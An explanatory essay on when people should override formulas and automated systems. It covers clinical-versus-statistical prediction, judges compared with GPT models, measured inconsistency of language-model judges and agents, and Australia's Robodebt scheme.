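Rorer and Goldberg used the psychosis-or-neurosis task, with the simple formula that Goldberg had worked out from actual diagnoses. The formula was right in 70% of the test cases. They first had the judges practise on new personality profiles with the correct diagnosis on the back. After some 4,000 practice judgements, none had equalled the formula. Then they gave some of the judges, including all the experts, the formula's answer for each patient and told them how accurate the formula was. Most improved a little, but every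 one would have done better by always following the formula.

Neither test gave clinicians much chance to find a broken leg, meaning a relevant fact that the formula didn't include. They had the same scores as the formula, so they could beat it only by seeing a pattern in the scores that it missed. The tests are evidence that people override a formula badly when they have no extra information, but we can't infer from them how well people do when they have some.

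Hiring managers have some knowledge of the context, because they read applicants' CVs and interview them. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that had introduced an online test for applicants to routine service jobs, similar to data entry or call centre work. The test scored applicants green (high potential), yellow (moderate) or red (low). The firms encouraged managers to consider the score but let them hire whomever they preferred. The median worker stayed only 99 days, and the first several weeks were paid training, so the firms cared a great deal about how long people stayed.

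The hiring test was useful but far from infallible. Relying on it raised the average length of stay by about 15%, according to NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, a summary of the research. But among workers who had left, those with green scores had stayed only 12 days longer than those with yellow scores, who had stayed 18 days longer than those with red.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went without a job, or a red applicant while a green or yellow one did. Their data covered 445 managers and 91,000 hires made after testing began. Managers who made more exceptions ended up with workers who left sooner, even when they had similar applicants to choose from. If these managers had made exceptions only when they had information the test missed, the workers they hired should have stayed longer.

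Managers could have made exceptions to get more productive workers, even if those workers stayed for less time. Hoffman and colleagues had data on output per hour for about a quarter of the hires and found no sign that exceptions went with higher output.

Hoffman and colleagues couldn't see job offers, which they acknowledge is a serious weakness of the study. A manager whose green applicants had all turned the job down would appear to have overruled the test despite trying to follow it. Some managers may also have had an unusually weak set of green applicants. Hoffman and colleagues tried to allow for both problems, but managers did not receive discretion at random. The study also compared managers who made many exceptions with managers who made few, so some exceptions may still have been excellent. It seems safest to conclude that the managers made too many exceptions, rather than that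 they knew nothing useful.

Some people hold useful information that a machine lacks. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe research by Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter on nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit. The nurses could detect that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. The researchers asked them to recount particular incidents in detail and compiled a list of the signs they had noticed. Some of these signs had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, which became a training programme for new nurses.

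A formula built from the published literature would have missed those signs. Whether the nurses should have overruled such a formula also depends on how often they suspected an infection in a healthy baby. But a missed infection can kill, while needless treatment usually does much less harm, so the threshold for acting on a nurse's suspicion would be low. Once researchers have written the signs down, a formula can use them too, and the nurses' advantage is then limited to new signs they notice that haven't been recorded.

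### When can a person trust a hunch?

Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgement goes wrong, while Klein had studied experts whose intuition works, such as fire commanders who sense that a building is about to collapse. They expected to disagree when they wrote their joint paper, but they mostly didn't. Both accept Herbert Simon's view that intuition is a form of recognition. Something in the situation reminds the expert of a pattern stored in memory, and the memory supplies the answer.

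This implies two conditions for trusting an intuition. The situation must contain cues that reliably go with the outcome, even if the expert can't name them, and the expert must have had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues. An experienced nurse judging whether a baby is sick meets both conditions. Predicting share prices fails the first, because the price would already reflect any public information that predicted it. The outcome doesn't have to be certain. Poker meets the first condition even though good players lose many hands, because skill at picking favourable bets improves with practice.

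Experience can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, and he didn't wash his hands between patients. His predictions kept coming true because he was spreading the disease.

In an earlier review of professions, James Shanteau found expertise in livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and grain inspectors, among others. He found poor performance in experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. The second list includes the clinicians who did worse than Goldberg's formulas and people who do the same job as the hiring managers. Nurses, doctors and auditors appeared on both lists because they were expert at only some parts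 of their work. An auditor might be very good with accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein think such patchy expertise is the rule.

The clerk's expertise is probably patchy too. She has seen thousands of payslips, and when she misreads one, a colleague or the claimant often points it out within days. She gets much less feedback on her sense of whether a claimant is lying. When she wrongly refuses someone, she may learn of the mistake months later if the person appeals, but she never will if they give up. She could go on refusing honest people for twenty years and believe that experience had improved her judgement.

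A clerk can't decide whether to overrule the machine by asking herself how sure she feels. Kahneman and Klein write that no inner signal distinguishes a correct intuition from a mistaken one, and that people often feel confident because the evidence fits together neatly, even when it is flimsy. Kahneman had learned this as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training. He felt that he understood each candidate and could tell how well they would do. Reports from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. For an office deciding whose overrides to trust, a record of how each clerk's past overrides turned out is therefore a better guide than how sure the clerk feels about the present one.

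### A world that has changed since someone built the machine

A machine that learns from past cases learns how things were when people handled those cases in the usual way. It can become wrong because of an outside change, such as a rise in rents, or because of changes caused by using the machine.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project in the mid-1990s whose researchers wanted to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, a neural network scored .86 on AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, scored .77.

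The project's researchers had also tried a system that learned readable rules, and one of its rules was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the data because pneumonia patients with a history of asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so good that they died less often than other patients. But the researchers meant to use the prediction to decide whom to admit. A hospital that followed it would have sent people with asthma home without the treatment that had lowered their death rate.

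Testing the model on past patients would not have exposed the mistake, because the asthma patients in the test set had received the same intensive care. A model without the asthma rule would have predicted those patients' deaths slightly less accurately. The accuracy figure that a doctor must have reason to override was measured when asthma patients still went to intensive care. A doctor who knows why they survived has good reason to set that figure aside for them, whatever the model scored overall. In the terms Dawes, Faust and Meehl used, the doctor has a theory that covers a case missing from the records, that of an asthma patient with pneumonia whom the hospital sends home.

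The researchers decided against using the neural networks on real patients. They had ways to fix the asthma problem, such as retraining without asthma patients or removing asthma from the data, but they worried that nobody could read a neural network to find out what else it had learned. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia had also received especially vigorous treatment, the network might have rated pregnancy as protective. The researchers chose logistic regression, even though it was less accurate. That model had learned the same thing about asthma, but they could see the weight it gave asthma and change it.

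Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of model on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, 10.9% of whom had died. The model adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus terms for a few pairs of features, so a doctor can inspect each curve and redraw it. It slightly beat logistic regression, with an AUC of .857 against .843. It too predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, and it did the same for patients with a history of chest pain or chronic lung disease. Caruana and colleagues suspected that the chest pain and lung disease patients, like those with asthma, had received earlier or more aggressive care, but they wanted someone to investigate before changing the model. That caution seems right, because doctors can usually think of a plausible explanation for any surprising result, and some of those explanations will be false.

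Whether the model was wrong depends on its use. In the lecture slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired version a good model for health insurers, since an insurer wants to know how many patients will die given the care they actually get. The model needs repair before a hospital uses it to choose treatment.

The same could happen at the welfare office. Suppose that families with a disabled child rarely fell behind on their rent because a caseworker visited them every month. A program trained on the office's records would rate these families as low-risk, and if the office then saved money by visiting only high-risk families, they would fall behind more often. The clerk could override the program for each such family, but what she knows applies to all of them, so the office would do better to correct the program once than to rely on every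 clerk to remember this each time. The office can't correct the program in advance for every broken-leg case, because nobody can list them all.

### A rule that gives a bad result

Any general rule will sometimes give a result its author would not have wanted. Suppose a rule stops housing benefit once a claimant has been away from home for three months. The rule makes sense for someone who has moved abroad, but much less for a woman who has spent three months in hospital. A program that stops her benefit has the facts right and has applied the rule correctly. A clerk who overrides it does so because she thinks the result is wrong.

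Judges often face this problem. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago have compared judges with language models in two experiments, both of which reuse cases that other researchers had already given to American federal judges.

The first case was an appeal in an international war crimes trial. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) had given each of 31 judges one of four versions of it. The versions differed in whether a weak precedent supported the lower court's decision and in legally irrelevant personal details about the defendant. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more. It had no detectable effect on the judges, but the rates at which they upheld the decision differed by 45% between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy and never mentioned the defendants'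 personal characteristics. With only about eight judges per version, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of precedent.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same materials to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. Precedent strongly affected its decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. Law students in the same experiment had shown this pattern too, while the judges had shown the reverse. Posner and Saran tried various ways of prompting the model to decide more like a human judge, and none worked.

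Their second experiment used a car accident case and the newer model GPT-5. The original study, Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022), gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide which state's law should govern the damages. An old rule applies the law of the place where the accident happened, while a modern standard applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which leaves the judge more to weigh. The researchers varied which court heard the case, where the accident happened, where the people involved lived, and whether the materials made the plaintiff or the defendant more sympathetic.

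GPT-5 gave the legally correct outcome in 100% of cases, and the judges in 52%. With two states' laws to choose between, guessing would be right about half the time. Klerman and Spamann had found "at best weak evidence" that the law influenced the judges.

Posner doesn't conclude that courts should replace judges with language models. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* (University of Chicago Law School, 2026) reports a lecture in which he pointed out that law students apply the law as rigidly as the models do, and asked whether anyone would want law students to be judges. In his view, judging has never been mechanical. Experienced judges draw on knowledge of courts and society that they don't write down. A language model learns from the written opinions, which give only what he calls the official story. For a close case, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about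 it."

On this view, some of what the experiments count as error is judges doing their job. A judge who sees that the rule would be cruel to a particular defendant bends it a little, which is one reason to have judges.

The experiments don't sufficiently support this view. The war crimes judges did respond to the defendant, but their response to legally irrelevant details could have been either mercy or favouritism, depending on whether the details bore on what the defendant deserved or only made the defendant likeable. An observer can't tell which it was, because the judges left those details out of their written reasons.

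The car accident judges are harder still to present as merciful, because Klerman and Spamann found no evidence that sympathy affected their decisions. In the 2021 version of their paper, Klerman and Spamann report that many of the judges awarded full compensation where the law seemed to require a cap. The judges may have thought such caps unjust, which would favour every injured plaintiff equally and so wouldn't show up as an effect of sympathy. But a judge who thinks all caps are unjust is objecting to the law in general, and the details of this case don't strengthen that objection. In their 2023 summary of the study, Spamann and Klerman add that judges who should have applied the modern standard tended to decide by the old place-of-accident rule, which confusion or habit explains better than wisdom does. Posner also acknowledged in his lecture that the judges had made some factual and legal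 errors.

The 52% figure, though, depends on the researchers' view of what the law required, and reasonable lawyers can disagree about how to apply a standard as loose as "most significant relationship." It is therefore a fairer measure of error for the judges who had a clear rule to apply than for those who had to weigh the states' connections to the dispute.

The debate about overriding formulas resembles a long-running one among lawyers about how much discretion to give judges. Strict rules give bad results in unusual cases. Discretion lets judges avoid those results, but it also lets them depart from the rule in ordinary cases, through carelessness or because they find one side more appealing. Spamann and Klerman note that critics of the modern standard for choosing between states' laws predicted this kind of bias. Discretion improves decisions overall only if judges' correct departures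 from the rule outweigh their mistaken ones.

In the case of the professor's leg, one can go to the cinema and see who was right. Nobody can check whether the woman in hospital should have kept her benefit, so an office can't measure how often its clerks' merciful overrides are correct, but it can check whether they are consistent. If clerks keep the benefit going for some hospital patients and stop it for others in the same position, at least some of the decisions are wrong, whatever one thinks of the rule. If nearly all the clerks make the same exception, that is a good argument for writing it into the rule, where it would also help claimants who get an unsympathetic clerk.

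In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, law professor Cox (2026) argues that someone may have every fact about a case and still be unsure what they ought to do, which she calls normative uncertainty. This complicates the common claim that a claimant has a right to the better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it, because we may not know what "better" means. Designers usually pick an objective beforehand and build the machine to pursue it, which can rule out any later doubt about whether the objective was right.

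Picking the most plausible objective can be a mistake, because it ignores the stakes. Suppose the officials at the ministry are 60% sure that the three-month rule should apply strictly to hospital patients. If they wrongly keep paying the woman's benefit, the office loses a few hundred pounds, but if they wrongly stop, she loses her home. They should keep paying, because a 40% chance of a serious wrong outweighs a 60% chance of a small one. A program built to follow the most plausible objective would stop the benefit in every such case.

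A programmer could build the doubt into the program by specifying how much weight each reading gets and how serious each mistake would be. Cox's objection therefore applies more to the way such machines are usually built than to machines in general. She doesn't think human judges are especially good in this respect either. She argues that a judge who responds sensibly to this kind of uncertainty will usually give an explanation that leaves out part of how the judge reached the decision. This weakens a common reason for favouring human judges, which is that they can explain their decisions.

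GPT-4o and GPT-5 followed the law in Posner and Saran's experiments, but the law doesn't settle every question. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports on a study that asked five AI systems whether someone should break a contract when a more profitable opportunity came along and damages would fully compensate the other side. Lawyers and economists have long disagreed about this. In the basic version, GPT-5 advised breaking the contract 100% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. An office that replaced its clerks' discretion with one of these models would get a fairly uniform policy on a disputed moral question, but the policy would depend on which company's model it had bought.

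## Are today's AI systems consistent?

Goldberg's argument for machines depends on their always giving the same answer to the same case. A formula does this, but the software an office buys today may be a language model, which writes text piece by piece, or an agent, a language model that chooses its own steps and uses tools such as a web browser or a database. Researchers who run these systems several times on the same case often get different answers.

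### From a formula to an agent

The welfare office could use four kinds of program, which the table lists from the most consistent to the least.

| Program | What it does with a claim | Why the same claim might get a different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed formula | Adds up a few figures | Someone enters the figures differently |
| Trained classifier with frozen weights | Sorts claims into "pay" and "refuse" | As above, and small details of the input can matter |
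| Language model | Reads the file and writes a recommendation | As above, plus chance in the choice of words, numerical effects on the server, and updates by the vendor |
| Agent | Decides what to look up, looks it up and acts | As above at every step, plus changes in whatever it looks up |

A classifier's weights are the numbers it learned from past claims. Once its makers freeze them, the classifier is a very long formula, and Goldberg's argument still applies. But it takes in much more than a short formula does. The income formula uses one figure for rent, while a classifier that reads letters responds to every word, so it may decide differently on two letters that state the same facts in different words. The office would consider both letters the same case, even though they are different inputs to the classifier.

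A language model's output varies partly by chance, and in an agent this variation builds up over many steps. If an agent takes its usual next step 98% of the time, and each step is independent of the others, it will follow its usual route through 20 steps about 67% of the time. The results may vary less than the routes, since different routes can lead to the same decision.

### Temperature

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each token, it gives every candidate a score and turns the scores into probabilities. It then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, which engineers call sampling. Temperature is the setting that controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, then

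probability of token i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose the model is about to write its recommendation. "Pay" has a score of 2, "refuse" has a score of 1, and nothing else is plausible. At a temperature of 1, the model will write "pay" 73% of the time. At 0.5 this rises to 88%, and at 2 it falls to 62%. At temperature zero the model always takes the token with the highest score, so it should write "pay" every time.

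In practice, answers can vary even at temperature zero. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. A computer that kept only three digits would calculate (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because it would round down twice, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. Real computers keep more digits, but the same thing happens on a smaller scale. A server handling many users' requests together may add numbers in a different order when it is busy. This hardly matters if one token scores far higher than the rest. But if "pay" and "refuse" have almost the same score, it can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from a different word.

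In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) list rounding and server load among the likely causes of variation at temperature zero. They also note that users can't set the temperature of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

### How often does a verdict change?

Companies often use language models to judge which of two answers to a question is better. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, tested how consistently two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, make such judgements. Each model judged each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times at a temperature of 1, on tasks from ethics to coding. The flip rate, the share of runs that departed from the most common verdict on a task, averaged 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

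The median flip rates were lower than these averages, at 4% and 6%, but each model had eight tasks with a rate above 20%. On one reasoning task, GPT-4.1-mini departed from its most common verdict in 56% of runs. The rate could exceed 50% because the model could also declare a tie.

The chance that two runs disagree is higher than the flip rate. If 86% of runs give one answer and 14% give the other, two runs picked at random will disagree 2 × .86 × .14 = 24% of the time.

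These figures probably overstate the variation in easier work, because Yagubyan chose pairs in which both answers were good. The order of the two answers also changed from run to run, so the flip rate reflects both chance and any effect of order. At temperature zero, with ten runs per task, the flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the servers, but the changing order could also explain some of them.

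*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) describes a much larger test at temperature zero. Ayyagari pinned each of four judge models to a single version. The judges compared answers from ten models with a fixed reference answer, repeating each comparison ten times. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 questions that users had put to chatbots, the flip rate was 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, between 5% and 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and only 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Ayyagari did not test what caused the flips. All the judges ran on Google's cloud service, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

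Most of Gemini's verdicts never changed between runs. Among the comparisons where the verdict did change, the flip rate was about 40%. An office using such a model would therefore treat most claims consistently, but its decisions on some close ones would depend largely on which run it happened to use.

### Are the models more consistent than people?

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three trained examiners and three language models grade the same 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar exam on a scale from 0 to 10. All the graders had the official grading rules and a model answer.

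The models then graded each answer three more times at temperature zero. The researchers measured each model's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Claude 4.6 Opus scored .998, Gemini 3.1 Pro .945 and GPT-5.4 Pro .877. The standard deviation of GPT-5.4 Pro's grades for the same answer averaged 0.39 points and was 1.16 points for one answer.

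The examiners agreed with one another much less than the three models did, but only on one of the exam's three questions.

| Answers | Agreement among the examiners | Agreement among the models |
|---|---|---|
| Questions 1 and 3 (10 answers) | .75 | .75 |
| Question 2 (5 answers) | −.34 | .68 |
| All 15 answers | .36 | .77 |

Three of the answers to question 2 reached the right conclusion without citing a decisive section of the law, and the grading rules didn't specify how to mark that. One examiner gave these answers 1, 1 and 2 points, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8.

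This doesn't show that people are less consistent than models. The strict examiner was strict all three times, so this looks like a settled disagreement about the rules. Akarajaradwong and colleagues didn't ask any examiner to grade the same answer twice, so we can't compare one examiner's consistency with one model's. The sample is also small, and the 95% confidence interval for overall agreement is −.09 to .71 for the examiners and .54 to .91 for the models.

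### The same case in different words

A model can give the same answer to the same text every time and still answer differently when the same case is described in other words. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 multiple-choice medical questions. GPT-4o-mini reworded each question in ten ways, such as replacing clinical terms with everyday ones, and the study kept 1,761 rewordings that passed automated checks and a clinician's review.

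The researchers then put the questions to 16 small models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters (another name for weights). They took whichever of the five options the model gave the highest probability, without random sampling, so each model worked much like a classifier with frozen weights. Even so, between 7% and 17% of rewordings changed the answer, depending on the model and the set of questions. For 15% to 37% of questions, at least one wording led to a right answer and another to a wrong one.

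The 15% was for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which got only 29% of the original questions in that set right, compared with about 20% for guessing. Its answers seldom changed between right and wrong partly because so many were wrong throughout. Much larger models might handle rewording better, but these results don't show whether they do.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested larger models on gain-loss framing, which presents the same odds as a chance of success or of failure, in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*. For example, a claimant might want to know whether to appeal against a refusal. One adviser tells the model that the appeal has a 40% chance of succeeding, and another that it has a 60% chance of not succeeding. A formula would receive the same number in both cases.

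Zhang and colleagues wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal rights, each with four probabilities of success. Seven models had to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain" at temperature zero. The models' answers changed with the framing in 32.4% of cases. The rate ranged from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini, and was 33.4% for GPT-5.

Only 0.63% of cases went from "yes" to "no" or the reverse. Nearly all the changes were to or from "uncertain". Most often, the model answered "uncertain" when it read about success and "no" when it read about failure. Such a change is less alarming than a reversal, but it could still matter to the claimant, who might appeal after hearing "uncertain" and give up after hearing "no".

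To check whether these changes were just the variation one would get by asking again, Zhang and colleagues ran three of the models three times on each version of 32 scenarios. Their answers differed much more between frames than between runs of the same frame. When the researchers put the probabilities into a standard form, the share of changed answers fell from 34.2% to 6.7%. An office could do something similar by having staff fill in a form instead of typing questions freely. People are also prone to gain-loss framing, but this study didn't test people on the same scenarios, so it can't show whether the models are more prone to it.

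Rewording a model's instructions can change its verdict even when the meaning stays the same. Yagubyan wrote two sets of instructions with the same meaning. One began by telling the model that it was an impartial judge, and the other asked it to act as a fair and unbiased evaluator. Both models judged ten pairs of answers 20 times under each set. The most common verdict differed between the two sets in 5 of the 20 combinations of model and answer pair.

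The order of the answers may matter too. GPT-4o-mini favoured the answer labelled A in 21 of the 29 tasks, and Yagubyan interprets this as a preference for whichever answer comes first. But GPT-4o-mini had also written all the A answers, so it might have been favouring its own style.

### When the vendor changes the model

The ministry's income formula stays the same until the ministry changes it. An office that rents a language model has less control, because the vendor decides when to replace the model and how long to keep old versions available. Ayyagari had planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but Google withdrew the older one from its service during the study. Pinning a version therefore protects an office from changes only until the vendor retires that version.

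Switching to a newer model can change many decisions at once. In Yagubyan's study, GPT-4o-mini and the newer GPT-4.1-mini agreed on the most common verdict for only 22 of 29 tasks. An office that switched from one to the other might refuse claims in March that it would have approved in April. Running either model more times wouldn't help, because their usual answers differ.

Compressing a model can affect its stability. Alkaeed and colleagues ran their main tests with weights rounded to four bits, which saves memory, and repeated some of the tests at 16 bits. Rewording changed 3% of LLaMA 3.1-8B's answers at 16 bits and 7% at four bits. The gap was smaller for most of the other models they checked.

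An update also makes old accuracy figures unreliable. If the clerk knows that the program was right 95% of the time last year, she can work out how strong her evidence must be to override it. After an update, that figure is out of date because it was measured on the old program, and the office would need to test the new one on claims for which the office already knows the correct decisions.

### Agents

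Rabanser and colleagues measured the consistency of agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents worked on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve searching the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used 26 airline tasks in which the agent might change a booking or issue a refund. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.

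Their main measure is outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, then

outcome consistency = average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

The formula comes from the variance of a result that is either a success or a failure. That variance is p(1 − p) and can't exceed .25, so dividing it by .25 and subtracting from 1 gives a score between 0 and 1. The score is 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)².

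| Share of attempts that succeed | Score for the task |
|---|---|
| .9 | (.8)² = .64 |
| .5 | 0² = 0 |
| 0 | (−1)² = 1 |

An agent that always fails gets a perfect score, because the measure is meant to separate consistency from accuracy. For example, one agent might always succeed at six tasks out of ten and always fail at the other four, while another succeeds 60% of the time at every task. Both are 60% accurate, but the first scores 1 and the second scores 0.04. The first would be much easier to use, since the office could give a clerk the four tasks that agent always fails.

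The measure has two weaknesses. It counts only success and failure, so if the right amount is £100, an agent that awards £90 one day and £400 the next scores 1, or perfectly consistent, because it failed both times. Five attempts are also too few to estimate the success rate p well. An agent that succeeds half the time should score 0, but by luck it would often get the same result in four or five of the attempts, so its score would average about .20.

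Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, and the latest ones weren't reliably better on both sets of tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between attempts. The agents tended to take the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Their use of computing also varied a lot, especially on GAIA.

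The researchers also calculated an overall reliability score from consistency, how well an agent copes with rewording and technical faults, and how well its stated confidence matches its results. The score rose only slightly over 24 months of new models, while accuracy improved much more. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The researchers tested only one way of connecting the models to their tools for each set of tasks, and another might have given different results.

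Agents will, to some extent, become more consistent as they become more accurate, since an agent that succeeds in 99% of its attempts can't have a consistency score below (.98)² = .96. Rabanser and colleagues counter that agents remain far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep designing harder ones. The second point doesn't apply well to the welfare office, where claims don't get harder just because agents improve. For routine claims, better models might well solve most of the problem.

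### Can repeated runs be averaged?

Unlike Goldberg's psychologist, language models don't get bored, ill or tired. They treat the last claim of the day the same way as the first, as long as the office starts a new conversation for each one. In one long conversation, earlier claims become part of the input for later ones and could affect the answers.

Noise is also easier to measure in a model than in a person. A clerk who sees the same file twice may recognise it, which spoils the test. The office could run the file through a model fifty times overnight, each time in a new conversation, and see how much the answers vary.

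Once the office has measured the noise, it could reduce it by averaging several runs, just as it could by averaging several clerks' awards, usually at a much lower cost. Suppose the correct award is £100, and the model's awards average £95 with noise of £6. The mean squared error of one run is 25 + 36 = 61. Averaging nine independent runs reduces it to 25 + 4 = 29, but no number of runs can bring it below 25.

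For yes-or-no decisions, the office could run the model several times and take the majority answer, which works best where the model is already fairly consistent. If the model answers "pay" in 80% of runs, the majority answer from 11 runs will be "pay" 99% of the time. If it answers "pay" in only 55% of runs, the majority answer will be "pay" 63% of the time.

Yagubyan found that a single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time on average. Three runs reached about 90%, and 11 runs reached 95%. But for the 15 least stable tasks, it took 15 runs to reach 90%, and even 50 weren't enough for 95%. These percentages measure agreement with the model's usual verdict, which may be wrong.

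The office could even fit a formula to the model's recommendations and use the formula instead, as Goldberg did with the psychologists. That would remove the noise completely, but it would also lose anything useful the model got from reading the letters.

Like the clerks' average, the average of many runs still contains any error that all the runs share. It also reflects the question's wording, so the office would have to vary the wording between runs or use a standard form.

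Results also depend on which model is the judge. Ayyagari listed 15 pairs of models in which one seemed likely to beat the other, for example because it was newer. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, 12 of these expectations held in all ten runs, but only 8 held for every judge that evaluated them. Someone who used only Gemini would have missed some of these disagreements, however many times they ran it.

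Averaging is hardest with agents, because they act. Once an agent has stopped a family's housing benefit and sent the letter, the office can't average that with ten other attempts. The office could first run the agent several times on a copy of its records and act only if most runs agreed, but the copy can't show how the landlord would have replied to a different letter.

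## What happens when a machine is consistently wrong?

An office that replaces inconsistent clerks with a consistent program may make fewer mistakes but do more harm, because the program's mistakes can all affect the same people.

### Scattered errors and repeated ones

Suppose 100 clerks together decide 10,000 claims a year, one per claimant, and each gets 10% wrong at random. A program gets only 8% wrong, but always for the same 800 claimants, whose earnings change from week to week.

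| | 100 clerks | One program |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions in a year | 1,000 | 800 |
| Wrong decisions for the 800 irregular earners | 80 | 800 |
| Wrong decisions for the other 9,200 | 920 | 0 |
| Chance that an irregular earner gets five wrong decisions in five years | 1 in 100,000 | Certain |

A family might get through one wrongful refusal by borrowing, but after five in a row it will probably lose its home. If the harm to a family grows faster than the number of mistakes made against it, the program can do more harm than the clerks even though it makes 200 fewer mistakes.

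Second opinions help much more with scattered errors than with consistent ones. If two clerks decide each claim independently and a third settles any disagreement, the result is wrong only when at least two of them err. This happens in 3 × .1² × .9 + .1³ = 2.8% of claims, or 280. Running the program three times still leaves 800 mistakes. A claimant who appeals to another clerk has a 90% chance of a correct decision, while one whose appeal goes back to the program will get the same answer.

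The best arrangement in this example combines the program with two clerks. The program and one clerk decide each claim separately, and the second clerk settles disagreements. When the program is wrong, the final decision is wrong if either clerk errs, which has a probability of .19. When the program is right, the final decision is wrong only if both clerks err, which has a probability of .01. The office then gets .08 × .19 + .92 × .01 = 2.4% of claims wrong, or 244 claims. This assumes that the program's answer doesn't influence the clerks and that they are no more likely to err on the claims it gets wrong.

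### Robodebt

The Australian government repeatedly made this kind of error between 2015 and 2019, in a welfare debt scheme known as Robodebt. The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly into fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. If the average was higher, the person had to explain the difference or repay the supposed overpayment.

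For example, a student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stop working and claim benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging spreads her A$13,000 over all 26 fortnights at A$500 each, so she appears to have hidden A$500 in every fortnight on benefits. The method works for someone whose pay never changes, but as the Royal Commission's expert wrote on Austaxpolicy, an Australian tax policy site, stable earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time jobs, especially students. The law based benefits on actual fortnightly income so that people got help when they earned little.

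The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) reports that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion in debts from about 433,000 people. The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people who had paid. In June 2026 a judge approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026).

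Staff might have caught the error, but the scheme had removed most of them from the process. The Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), explains that compliance officers had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacting each person and, if necessary, asking employers for details. From September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 notices a week, and its expected savings depended on keeping staff out. It deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letters. A 2022 inquiry text copied by Barnold Law (2022) uses the case of a client with a brain injury to show that employees could not override the automated process.

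People who received the letters now had to find the errors, sometimes by producing payslips from five years earlier, although the department had told them on its website to keep payslips for six months. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people had made contact. When people did not respond, the system used the average.

Some officials saw the problem. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful, but the proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues while they were preparing the proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. A manager told the Royal Commission that senior staff resisted an overhaul because budget targets required many cases (The New Daily, *Top staff resistant to Robodebt overhaul*,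 2022). Other public servants said they felt silenced when they raised concerns (Macdonald, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, 2023).

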